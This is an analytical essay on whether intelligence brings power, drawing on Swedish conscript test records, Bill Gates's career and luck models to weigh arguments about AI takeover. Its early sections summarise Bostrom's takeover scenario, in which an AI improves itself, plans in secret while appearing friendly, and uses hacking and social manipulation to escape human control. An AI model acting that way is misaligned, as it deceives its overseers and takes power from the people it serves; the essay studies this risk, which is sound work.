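# Which human abilities have led to power, and what that suggests about AI

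## The question, and how human careers can answer it

Part of the debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Many writers who fear an AI takeover assume that it does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Humans are weaker than gorillas but have cleverer brains, and the gorillas' survival now depends more on human choices than on anything gorillas do. A superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, might have the same relation to humanity. The prospect is most alarming if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, but there are many historical examples of people with very different abilities trying to get others to do what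 they wanted.

Critics say that this history counts against the assumption. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that "the physicists are not running the world." He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built a global empire. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) writes that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She adds that elected representatives seem only slightly smarter than the public, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

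Proponents accept most of these facts but deny that they matter much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they reply that by "intelligence" they mean whatever separates humans from mice. On this definition, a politician who outmanoeuvres a physicist is no counterexample, because charisma comes from the brain just as engineering does. Proponents also reply that humans differ too little in intelligence for their careers to show what a much larger difference would do. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, puts Einstein and the "village idiot" almost side by side on a scale that runs from mice to minds far beyond Einstein's.

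### Power and the things that resemble it

Power here means the ability to get one's way in the world, above all by directing other people and their resources. Wealth, status and fame often accompany power, but each can exist without it. Wealth is a claim on goods and services, and a lottery winner may be richer than a general but unable to command any soldiers. Status is how highly others regard someone, and a revered poet may have plenty of it though nobody takes orders from him. Fame is how many people know someone's name.

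There are records of people's income and the offices they hold, but mostly not of their power, so researchers tend to study income and office and draw conclusions about power. Grace's earnings figures are about wealth and her point about representatives is about office, so neither measures how much a person can get others to do.

Power also varies in reach and in depth. A prime minister directs millions of people within limits set by law and habit, while a cult leader may direct only a thousand, who will die if he tells them to. Ranking the two on a single scale would hide this difference.

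### Abilities, and what a person starts with

General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems, which cognitive tests measure in common. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, so psychologists treat general intelligence as one trait. In this report, a person's "intelligence" means this trait unless otherwise stated.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" in a broad sense that covers everything a mind does to reach its goals, including charm and cunning. Bostrom meant something close to this in 1997, when he defined superintelligence as superiority in practically every field, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" (quoted on the online forum LessWrong).

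The broad sense of intelligence can make the argument circular. Patel describes telling an acquaintance that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The acquaintance asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel came to agree that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that this definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If success is the only evidence of ability, then the claim that ability brings success is true by definition, and Stalin's career can't show whether it did. Judging a person's abilities on separate evidence avoids this problem. That evidence could be test scores, early work, or what colleagues and enemies wrote before anyone knew the outcome. It also helps to consider each part of the broad sense separately.

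Besides general intelligence, social skill and ruthlessness matter most. Social skill is the ability to read, persuade and recruit other people and keep them loyal. Ruthlessness is a readiness to deceive, betray or harm others for gain. It is a disposition rather than an ability, since almost anyone is able to break a promise, even though many people won't. But it gives a person more options, so it belongs in any account of how people rise to power. The desire for power belongs there too. Most physicists have never sought power, so their lack of it is little evidence of how they would fare if they tried.

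Other advantages come from resources outside the mind, such as money, weapons, followers, information and the accumulated work of a society. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average American today, who is no cleverer but can order drinks from across the ocean.

Position is a place in an organisation or social order that leads other people to act on what one says. Much of its effect comes from legitimacy, the belief among those who obey that a ruler or body has the right to command. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* describes the powerful person as the key to a world full of locks, which he either arranged himself or found already in place. A bank releases a billionaire's money when he signs for it, but would ignore the same signature from a cleverer stranger. The essay treats intelligence as the capacity for privilege escalation,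 a computer security term for obtaining permissions that nobody meant to grant.

The essay also makes two claims that human careers can test. The first is that power usually grows in proportion to the power a person already has, so cleverness matters less than the starting point. The second is that probably no individual since humans began to allocate resources by privilege has made the sudden, enormous jump in power that writers on AI imagine. The essay nonetheless predicts that a sufficiently superior AI could make one. Zhu Yuanzhang, a destitute orphan who founded the Ming dynasty, is an obvious test of the second claim, though his rise took many years.

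Luck is what remains: events that helped or hurt a person and that the person neither caused nor could have foreseen.

### What a single AI would need

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world against all opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an EA Forum entry, notes that what counts as such a lead depends on the circumstances, because a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since the winner has to be safe from attack afterwards.

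No human has held such an advantage over the whole world, so the nearest cases are regional. In Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers of her post *Superintelligence 7* (2014) suggested Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies explained much of the conquerors' success. One reader replied that an AI could find human allies too.

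An AI could do terrible harm without taking over the world. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposes the weaker idea of a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. An AI might act too early and fail to take over, but still kill hundreds of millions of people. Or it might seek only the freedom to act on its own. Human careers are more informative about these lower thresholds because people have crossed some of them.

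Bostrom also listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary from the same reading group, gives them as follows.

| Superpower | Use to an AI that seeks control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support, steering what people do |
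| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover |

A skill counts as "super" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. But an AI need not begin with all six, because one strong skill might produce the others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research could build itself better social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself, then plans in secret while appearing friendly, and finally carries out the plan openly.

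In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go through the list and doubt that these abilities would let an AI take power. They argue that hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, and that societies do not pick their leaders from the top of those professions. An AI that improves itself may run into limits of hardware and energy. A large advantage in intelligence may also do little for social manipulation, since people struggle to talk a dog out of a bone. Strategizing yields less as plans grow longer, because the world is too chaotic for even a far better analyst to predict. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, so their doubts about what AI could do were forecasts. But their claim about how societies choose leaders is about people,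 so we can test it against the historical record.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, raised a more basic objection. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule them. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It protested that Davis had credited Bostrom with stronger claims than he made, including "virtual omnipotence". That correction is reasonable, but the elephant comparison is also a problem for much more modest claims.

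Of Bostrom's six abilities, human careers provide the most evidence about social manipulation and strategizing, which politicians, swindlers and conquerors use constantly. They provide some evidence about money and superior weapons, but almost none about intelligence amplification, because no human has been able to rebuild his own brain.

### How able are the powerful, and how powerful do the able become?

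These sound like the same question, and much of the argument between critics and proponents comes from treating them as one.

In an imaginary country of 10 million adults, the ablest 0.1% are a group of 10,000. If an ordinary adult has a one in 100,000 chance of rising to rule, and a member of the ablest group has ten times that chance, then over time the 9,990,000 ordinary adults would supply about 100 rulers and the ablest group would supply one. The ablest would make up only about 1% of rulers despite their tenfold advantage.

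In general, if a group makes up a share *p* of the population and membership multiplies a person's chance by *m*, the group's share of the rulers is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.001, a multiplier of 10 means the most able thousandth supply 1% of rulers, and a multiplier of 100 means they supply about 9%. They would need a multiplier of nearly 1,000 to supply half. So even if cleverness helps a great deal, we should expect that the cleverest people do not run the world. The critics are right that they don't, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks against cleverness helping people gain power.

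It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much intelligence helps. If every ruler in the imaginary country came from the more intelligent half of the population, a person in that half would still have only about one chance in 50,000 of ruling, twice the national average.

The second question is the one that matters for AI, because the worry is about how an agent's prospects change as its abilities rise, given its resources and position. Biographies of rulers mostly answer the first question.

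### Choosing the cases

Biographies also suffer from selection on the outcome. They cover only people who succeeded, so a trait those people share with the failures can look like a cause of success. A historian might examine ten officers who seized power in coups, find that nine were reckless, and conclude that recklessness helps coups succeed. But if 90 reckless officers attempted coups and nine succeeded, while ten cautious officers attempted them and one succeeded, then both types succeeded one time in ten. Recklessness did not improve an officer's chances of success, though it may have made him more likely to attempt a coup.

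The remedy is to look at people who failed too, so each case was chosen because it has documented rivals or failures to compare with the success. The cases cover several routes to power: founding companies, fraud and organised crime, cults, speeches, control of appointments, founding empires, and conquest by small expeditions. Two disputes over whom people would obey, one in Madrid in 1981 and one at the company OpenAI in 2023, show the effects of position and legitimacy over a few days. The same questions apply to every case: what could this person do, what did they start with, and who else had the same abilities and failed?

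The comparison solves only part of the problem, because chroniclers write more about winners than losers and tend to describe a man as a genius once he commands an army. A handful of famous lives is also not enough to estimate a multiplier like the one in the imaginary country. That requires records of people who were assessed when young, before anyone knew which of them would rise, including those who never did. The Swedish army's tests of conscripts come close to meeting this requirement.

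## Swedish test records: how far intelligence predicts income, management and office

For decades Sweden drafted nearly all its young men, and the army tested them before they served. The tests took two days, usually at age 18, and included a medical examination, a written reasoning test and an interview with a psychologist. Researchers can link each man's scores to his later tax records, occupation and any election he stood in.

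### What the army measured

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) describes the written test, which covers verbal, numerical, spatial and technical problems. The army's expert, Berit Carlstedt, considers it a good measure of general intelligence. Men took it around the end of secondary school, so university cannot have raised their scores. They also had a reason to try, because better results led to better postings. The scale runs from 1 to 9, with 5 for the middle fifth of men and 9 for the top 4%. Each step is half a standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in a population. One SD is 15 points on an IQ scale.

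The psychologist's score also runs from 1 to 9, and depends on such things as whether the young man has friends, takes responsibility, finishes what he starts and copes with stress. Economists call this non-cognitive ability. It is the closest thing to a measure of social skill for a whole population, though much of it concerns persistence and calm rather than persuasion, and the known criteria do not include ruthlessness. The psychologist saw the man's test result and school grades before the interview, so the two scores are not fully independent, but their correlation is only 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many men did well on one but not the other.

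### Mayors, members of parliament and chief executives

Dal Bó and colleagues combined the army's scores with the names of the more than 200,000 people who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010. They wanted to know whether Swedish democracy selects able leaders. Some economic models predict that it won't, because able people can earn more elsewhere.

Scores rose with each higher level of political office. The table gives the 2011 averages for men born between 1951 and 1980. For comparison, the average man scored 5.1 on the cognitive test, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

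| Group | Cognitive score | SDs above the average man | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who lost | 5.5 | 0.21 | 5.5 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 0.42 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.58 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.68 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.37 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.58 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.84 | 6.8 |
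| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.89 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.21 | 6.5 |

The leadership score comes from the psychologist's interview. The army gave it only to men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test, and their average leadership score was 5.3.

On an IQ scale, the average chief executive of a large firm would score about 113, the average doctor 118 and the average mayor 109. Mayors and members of parliament did a little better over the whole of 1991 to 2010, averaging 6.4 and 6.7 on the test's own scale. About one man in five scores higher than the average large-firm chief executive, so these people are cleverer than most, but not exceptionally so.

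The ranking by cognitive score also differs from the ranking by power. Doctors score highest, although most of them direct only a few people. Medical schools select students largely on grades, which keeps out most men with modest scores, while nobody has to pass an exam to become a mayor. Academic economists score higher than every group of politicians and executives on the cognitive test, but lower than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives in the interview. Mayors score slightly lower than members of parliament on both measures, even though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Swedish municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and employ a fifth of its workforce.

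A man's own abilities seem to matter in Swedish politics, not only the schooling and connections that a privileged family can provide. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own brothers, who would score the same if family background explained everything. The politicians outscored their brothers on the cognitive test by 70% of the margin by which they outscored the population, and for the leadership score the figure was 78%. Their fathers also had nearly average incomes, whereas the fathers of doctors and large-firm chief executives were noticeably richer, so a man can succeed in Swedish politics without a rich father. These findings may not hold where candidates need a fortune to run. In Sweden the parties pay for most campaigning, and the vast majority of municipal candidates who campaign individually spend less than $600.

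### How well the scores pick out a chief executive

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, comes closer than the averages in the table to showing an able man's chance of reaching these positions. It uses the enlistment records of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The data include each man's cognitive score, his score from the psychologist and his height.

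Adams and colleagues defined a large company as one with assets of more than 10 billion Swedish kronor, about $1.3 billion. Only 148 of the men ran one. Their median cognitive score was higher than that of 83% of the population, and their median non-cognitive score was higher than that of 92%. The researchers then combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. Non-cognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. An extra centimetre of height counts about as much here as 0.9 IQ points. On the combined measure, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5% of men.

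These figures are enough to calculate the multiplier from the imaginary country, at least for this one job. If the top 5% of men supply half of the chief executives, a man in that group is 19 times (95/5) as likely to become one as a man outside it. The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 12 for the top 8% in non-cognitive ability alone, and about 5 for the top 17% in cognitive ability alone.

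Men in the top 5% were about nineteen times as likely as other men to run a large company, but the job is so rare that they still had very little chance of getting it. Half of the 148 chief executives, or 74 men, came from the top 5%, a group of more than 60,000. About one in 850 men in that group ran a large company during those seven years, compared with about one in 16,000 of the other men.

Some of the men whose combined traits beat those of the median large-company chief executive wanted other careers and became doctors or academics. But about 18,000 of them were managers in business, and 3,610 of those managers already ran smaller companies. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many ambitious managers would have turned down the top job. They conclude that the traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient. Experience, connections, luck or some ability that the army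 did not measure could determine which of the thousands of men with these traits get there, but the records can't be used to separate these explanations.

The traits also explain little of the difference among chief executives, only about 7% of the variation in the size of their firms and 9% of the variation in their pay. Part of the reason is range restriction, which is the weakening of a correlation when one variable differs little among the cases studied. Cognitive ability varies much less among large-company chief executives than among men in general, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the nine-point scale instead of 1.9.

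Cognitive ability continued to matter at high levels, as far as this scale can show. Men in the top 4% on the cognitive test made up 17% of the large-company chief executives, a little over four times their share of the population. The next 13% made up about 33%, two and a half times their share. These numbers are small, since 17% of the 148 large-company chief executives is only 25 men. But Adams and colleagues also looked at pay among all the chief executives, splitting the top 4% into quarters, and found that pay rose almost in a straight line with ability.

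### Do the highest earners stop getting cleverer?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) reached a different conclusion about income in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, which compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average scores rose with wages across most of the range, but levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean once wages passed about €60,000 a year. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive abilities.

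The University of Amsterdam's account of the work (2023) suggests that luck probably plays a major role, along with the social environment a person is born into. Luck could produce this pattern through cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely, regardless of merit. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a post on the blog Oikofuge, explains a model of this process by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. Simulated people go through a series of trials, where their chance of success depends partly on skill and partly on their earlier results. If earlier results matter little, the most successful people are also the most skilled, but if they matter a lot, the people at the very top are less skilled on average than those slightly below them. This happens because a lucky start can carry some of the many moderately skilled people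 to the top, while it hardly helps the few highly skilled people, who succeed often anyway.

The model shows that luck could cause a plateau, but there are other possible causes. Family money and connections may decide who gets the best-paid jobs. Success in those jobs may depend more on motivation, social skill or creativity than on reasoning. Some very clever men may also prefer a university post to a larger salary.

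Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, adds two explanations that concern the data. High earners can sometimes turn their wages into capital income, which would misplace them on a scale of earnings. The Swedes who later earned the most may also have tended not to take the test seriously.

Terviö had a particular reason to look for problems in the data, because he found no plateau in Finland. The Finnish army also tests its conscripts, and his graph for them looks almost the same as the Swedish one up to the top tenth of earners, where it gets steeper instead of flattening. Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest possible score, and the group's average was at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. He called the difference between the countries a mystery. In a later paper, *Steeper at the Top*,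 Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö found the same steepening in Norway. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), adds that some high-scoring men have very low earnings, while men with the lowest scores are almost absent among top earners.

Results from two neighbouring countries contradict the Swedish plateau, so it is weak evidence that intelligence stops helping above some level. In both Sweden and Finland, the best-paid men score well above average on the test, but most do not score near the top.

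### Income, wealth and a correlation as a bet

Results from other countries are similar. In *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2007), Tarmo Strenze pooled studies that had followed people over time. Intelligence correlated at about 0.56 with later education, 0.43 with occupational status and only 0.20 with income. Parents' social position and school grades predicted success nearly as well as intelligence did. In the Swedish data of Dal Bó and colleagues, the cognitive score correlates at 0.51 with years of schooling and 0.17 with earnings. The earnings figure is on the low side because they first removed the effects of education and sector of employment, through which intelligence has much of its effect on earnings.

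It is easier to judge a correlation of 0.20 as a bet. Suppose we pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher test score also has the higher income. If both quantities follow a bell curve (after rescaling income, which is very unequal), the probability of winning is

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π,

where *r* is the correlation. For *r* = 0.20 this is 56%, only a little better than a coin toss. For education, with *r* = 0.56, it is 69%.

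The advantage is larger at the extremes. On the same assumptions, a person with an IQ of 130 has about a 2.5% chance of being in the top 1% of earners, nearly three times the chance of a person with an IQ of 100 (about 0.9%). Still, about 97.5% of people with an IQ of 130 don't reach the top 1%.

Intelligence predicts wealth less well than income. Jay Zagorsky's *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007), a study of about 7,400 Americans, found that each extra IQ point went with up to $616 more income a year, but found no reliable relation between IQ and wealth after holding other factors constant. Some of those factors may be ways in which intelligence leads to wealth, so clever people may still end up richer. But the result suggests that a person can earn a lot without accumulating much, and someone would need wealth to buy a newspaper or finance a political party.

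The psychologist's interview, which measures non-cognitive ability, often predicts careers better than the cognitive test. In *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (2011), Erik Lindqvist and Roine Vestman, also using Swedish enlistment data, found that men with long unemployment or very low earnings typically lacked non-cognitive rather than cognitive ability. Non-cognitive ability also seemed especially valuable to managers. Per-Anders Edin and colleagues, in *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022), found that its effect on pay in Sweden grew between 1992 and 2013, most of all in the private sector and at the top of the wage scale. Adams and colleagues found the two abilities more evenly matched. Among Swedish men in general, one SD of non-cognitive ability went with about 11% more pay and one SD of cognitive ability with about 10%, but among chief executives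 cognitive ability had the slightly larger effect.

Reasoning ability seems to matter far more for invention. Terviö cites Finnish research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median. That fits Patel's example of Trevithick, whose engine made other people powerful.

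### Guessing the IQ of presidents

Most rulers never took such tests, so some psychologists have tried to estimate their scores from biographies. The best-known attempt is Dean Keith Simonton's *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership* (2006), which covers the 42 US presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. All of their estimated scores were above average, and John Quincy Adams had the highest, at about 170. Presidents with higher estimates tended to get better ratings for their performance in office.

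These numbers deserve little confidence. Simonton started from IQ estimates for only eight presidents, which the psychologist Catherine Cox had made in 1926 from accounts of their early lives. He estimated the rest statistically from other researchers' ratings of the presidents' personalities and intellectual brilliance. The raters already knew how each presidency had turned out, so the correlation with performance may be partly circular.

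The childhood records are uneven too. John Quincy Adams was the son of a president and kept a diary from the age of 12, so his biographers had plenty of precocious remarks to quote. A boy of equal ability on a frontier farm would have left almost no record. The estimates also leave out everyone who wanted to be president and failed. Swedish members of parliament, who took a test, averaged about 110. Presidents may well be cleverer than that, but the method of estimation could account for much of the difference.

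### Who is missing from the records

The Swedish scores cover only men, although women make up about a quarter of mayors and two-fifths of members of parliament. The scores also come from a rich, stable democracy where parties promote people through ranked lists and courts enforce contracts. A reputation for betrayal is a serious handicap in such a system, but it may be much less of one in a civil war, where the value of a good school record is also less clear.

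The test also gives everyone in the top 4% the same maximum score of 9, so most of these comparisons don't distinguish a man with an IQ of 127 from one with an IQ of 160. This matters for arguments that extend the results to higher intelligence, including Barak and Edelman's inference from such scores to AI.

The main limitation of these records is that nobody in them has extreme power. A Swedish mayor can raise a local tax and build a school, but answers to a council and can lose the job at the next election. The chief executive of a large company answers to a board. Most of these people also rose within existing organisations, where someone else chose them for the post. In the data of Adams and colleagues, founders, who had to create their organisations, scored a little lower on both the test and the interview than the chief executives of companies without family owners.

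## Bill Gates and other founders: skill, luck and early advantage

Bill Gates started Microsoft with his schoolfriend Paul Allen in 1975, and twenty years later he was the richest person in the world. He is a good test case because there is evidence of his ability from before he was famous, and because another man nearly got the contract that made Microsoft's fortune.

### The IBM contract

Gates was clever. He scored 1590 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American university entrance test. As a student at Harvard, he worked on a standard mathematical puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part of it. He found a faster method, and nobody improved on it for about thirty years.

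He also had very unusual access to computers. In 1968 the mothers' club at Lakeside, his private school in Seattle, used money from a rummage sale to pay for a terminal connected to a distant computer. Gates was about 13, and most university students had nothing comparable. A local company then gave him and a few other pupils free time on its machine in return for finding bugs in its software. By the time he founded Microsoft at 19, Gates had been programming for about seven years.

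Other Lakeside pupils had the same terminal and did little with it, so access alone doesn't explain Gates's success. But Kent Evans, his closest friend, shared his enthusiasm, and Gates has called him the best student in their class. Evans died in a climbing accident in 1972.

Gates's parents could afford Lakeside and Harvard, and he could leave Harvard knowing that failure would not ruin him. His father was a prominent lawyer, and his mother sat on the board of a national charity with John Opel, the president of IBM, then the dominant computer company. Opel reportedly recognised the family name when his staff mentioned Microsoft. The connection may have helped, but IBM already had a reason to visit Microsoft because it sold programming languages for most small computers.

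In the summer of 1980, IBM was rushing to build its first personal computer. It needed programming languages and an operating system, the basic software that runs a machine's other programs. Microsoft didn't have an operating system, so Gates sent IBM to Gary Kildall, who had a doctorate in computer science and whose system, CP/M, was the standard on small machines. Kildall was away on other business when IBM's team arrived, and his wife, who ran the company with him, would not sign IBM's one-sided secrecy agreement. Accounts differ on whether he met the team later that day, but they reached no deal, and IBM went back to Gates.

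Allen knew of a rough operating system, modelled on CP/M, that a programmer at another Seattle company had written in a few months. Microsoft bought it for a total of about $75,000 without revealing that IBM was the customer. IBM paid Microsoft a modest fixed sum, but the contract left Microsoft free to license the system to other manufacturers. Gates expected other companies to copy IBM's new computer, because they had already copied its larger ones. IBM expected to make its money from selling the machines.

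Kildall protested that Microsoft's new system resembled his own, CP/M, and IBM agreed to offer both. But IBM charged $240 for CP/M and $40 for Microsoft's system, and hardly anyone bought CP/M. Kildall was at least Gates's equal as a programmer and began with the better product and the stronger market position. Gates was more willing to accept IBM's terms, and he saw which clause in the contract would matter. He was also lucky that IBM needed a second supplier.

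### A lead that grew by itself

A program written for one operating system would not run on another, so buyers wanted the system with the most programs, and programmers wrote for the system with the most buyers. From 1982 other companies sold copies of IBM's machine, which needed Microsoft's software to run the same programs. Each machine they sold made Microsoft's system more attractive to programmers.

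By the 1990s even IBM could not reverse this. According to Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson's findings of fact in *United States v. Microsoft* (1999), IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract programmers to its own system, OS/2. At its peak OS/2 had about 2,500 programs and a tenth of the market, while Windows, Microsoft's later system, had more than 70,000 programs. The courts found that Microsoft had also broken the law to protect its monopoly.

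This is a case of cumulative advantage, and a simple model shows how much it can magnify an early accident. Suppose two operating systems have one user each, and each new buyer picks a system with probability equal to its current share of users. Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn. The shares eventually settle, and although the products are identical, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If one system starts with two users and the other with one, the leader has a three in four chance of finishing ahead. If buyers favour the larger system by more than its share of users, one system ends up with almost the whole market.

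### Running the same market eight times

We can't rerun 1980 to see how often Gates would have won, but the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts did something similar with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. To check that the bands were obscure, they ran a survey about similar bands they had left out of the experiment, and included an invented one. About as many people claimed to have heard of the invented band as of most of the real ones.

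The site assigned visitors at random to one of nine groups. In one group, people saw only the names of bands and songs, so their downloads measured how appealing each song was by itself. In the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, people also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads and had about 700 participants. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order on a grid, and in the second they appeared in a single list with the most popular at the top.

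People were influenced by other people's choices, especially in the second experiment. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that participants in the ranked worlds had almost a 50% chance of listening to the most popular song, but only about a 5% chance for one in the middle of the ranking. As a result, downloads became much more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song is equally popular and 1 when one song gets every download, was 0.19 when participants had no information about other people's choices and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the ranked worlds.

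Different songs also won in different worlds. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of 52metro's song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of 48 in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another.

But appeal mattered a lot on average. The songs' average ranks across the eight worlds correlated at 0.93 between the two experiments, so the same songs tended to do well even though no single world was a reliable guide. A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, also found that visible download counts made success more unequal and less predictable, but outcomes varied less than in the second experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because each participant listened to about twice as many songs, which gave good songs a better chance of being noticed.

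*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes a separate experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers secretly reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs recovered in the long run.

The experiment suggests that a market can produce a dominant winner from a small early lead, and that quality still improves a product's odds. We can't infer from it how much luck contributed to Gates's success. Salganik and colleagues point out that social influence is probably stronger in real markets than on a small website, which would make outcomes less predictable. But Gates, unlike a song, could use his early lead to negotiate licences, hire programmers and attack competitors.

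### Founders who try again

Another way to separate skill from luck is to see whether successful founders succeed again. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues examined several thousand American companies backed by venture capital (money from investors who specialise in risky young firms) between 1986 and 2003. Lerner (2010) reports in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* that founders who had already taken a company to the stock market had a 30% chance of doing so with their next one. The chance was 18% for first-time founders and 20% for those who had previously failed.

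Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2009) found in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* that founders who had already succeeded did better with their next company than other founders. If success were pure luck, they would have done no better. Still, 70% of them did not repeat their success. The successful founders were good at choosing the right industry and the right year to enter it. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues suggest that suppliers and customers notice this skill and commit more resources to a proven founder's next company. Part of the advantage may therefore have come from reputation, which could also help a founder who was merely lucky the first time.

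Founders have some of the traits that the Swedish records would lead us to expect. Levine and Rubinstein (2016), in *Smart and Illicit*, separated Americans who owned incorporated businesses from other self-employed people, such as the owner of a one-man repair service. The incorporated owners had scored higher on aptitude tests as teenagers and had more self-esteem, but had also engaged in more illicit activities. They tended to be white, male and from richer families. In an article for the London School of Economics, Levine and Rubinstein add that smart teenagers who broke rules were more likely to become successful entrepreneurs than equally smart ones who obeyed them.

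Gates, who lost a summer of computer time for breaking the rules, fits this pattern. But teenage rule-breaking is only a rough sign of ruthlessness, since it could equally reflect a taste for risk or a dislike of authority. Many owners of incorporated businesses are people like dentists with their own practices, so the study is evidence about running a successful business, which is much more common than building a company like Microsoft.

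Gates was unusually young for a successful founder. Azoulay, Jones and colleagues found in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020) that the founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new American companies were 45 on average. The average for all 2.7 million founders in the data was 42, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*. Azoulay and colleagues also found that founders with experience in the same industry succeeded much more often. At 19, Gates had more experience programming small computers than almost any 45-year-old, because the industry had barely begun.

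### A simulation in which luck decides

The strongest claim for luck comes from a computer model. Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, simulate 1,000 people over working lives of 40 years. It works as follows:

1. Each person gets a fixed talent between 0 and 1. Talent follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital.
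2. The people stand still on a square map while 500 events, half of them lucky and half unlucky, drift about at random.
3. Every six months, the program checks whether an event has come close to each person.
4. An unlucky event always halves the person's capital.
5. A lucky event doubles it, but only with a probability equal to the person's talent. Someone with a talent of 0.6 benefits from 60% of lucky events.

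In a typical run of the simulation, the 20 richest people ended with 44% of all the capital. The richest person had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average, and finished with 2,560 units, while the most talented person finished with less than one unit. The richest person had a talent above 0.8 in only 3% of 100 runs. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that luck matters more than talent in reaching very high success.

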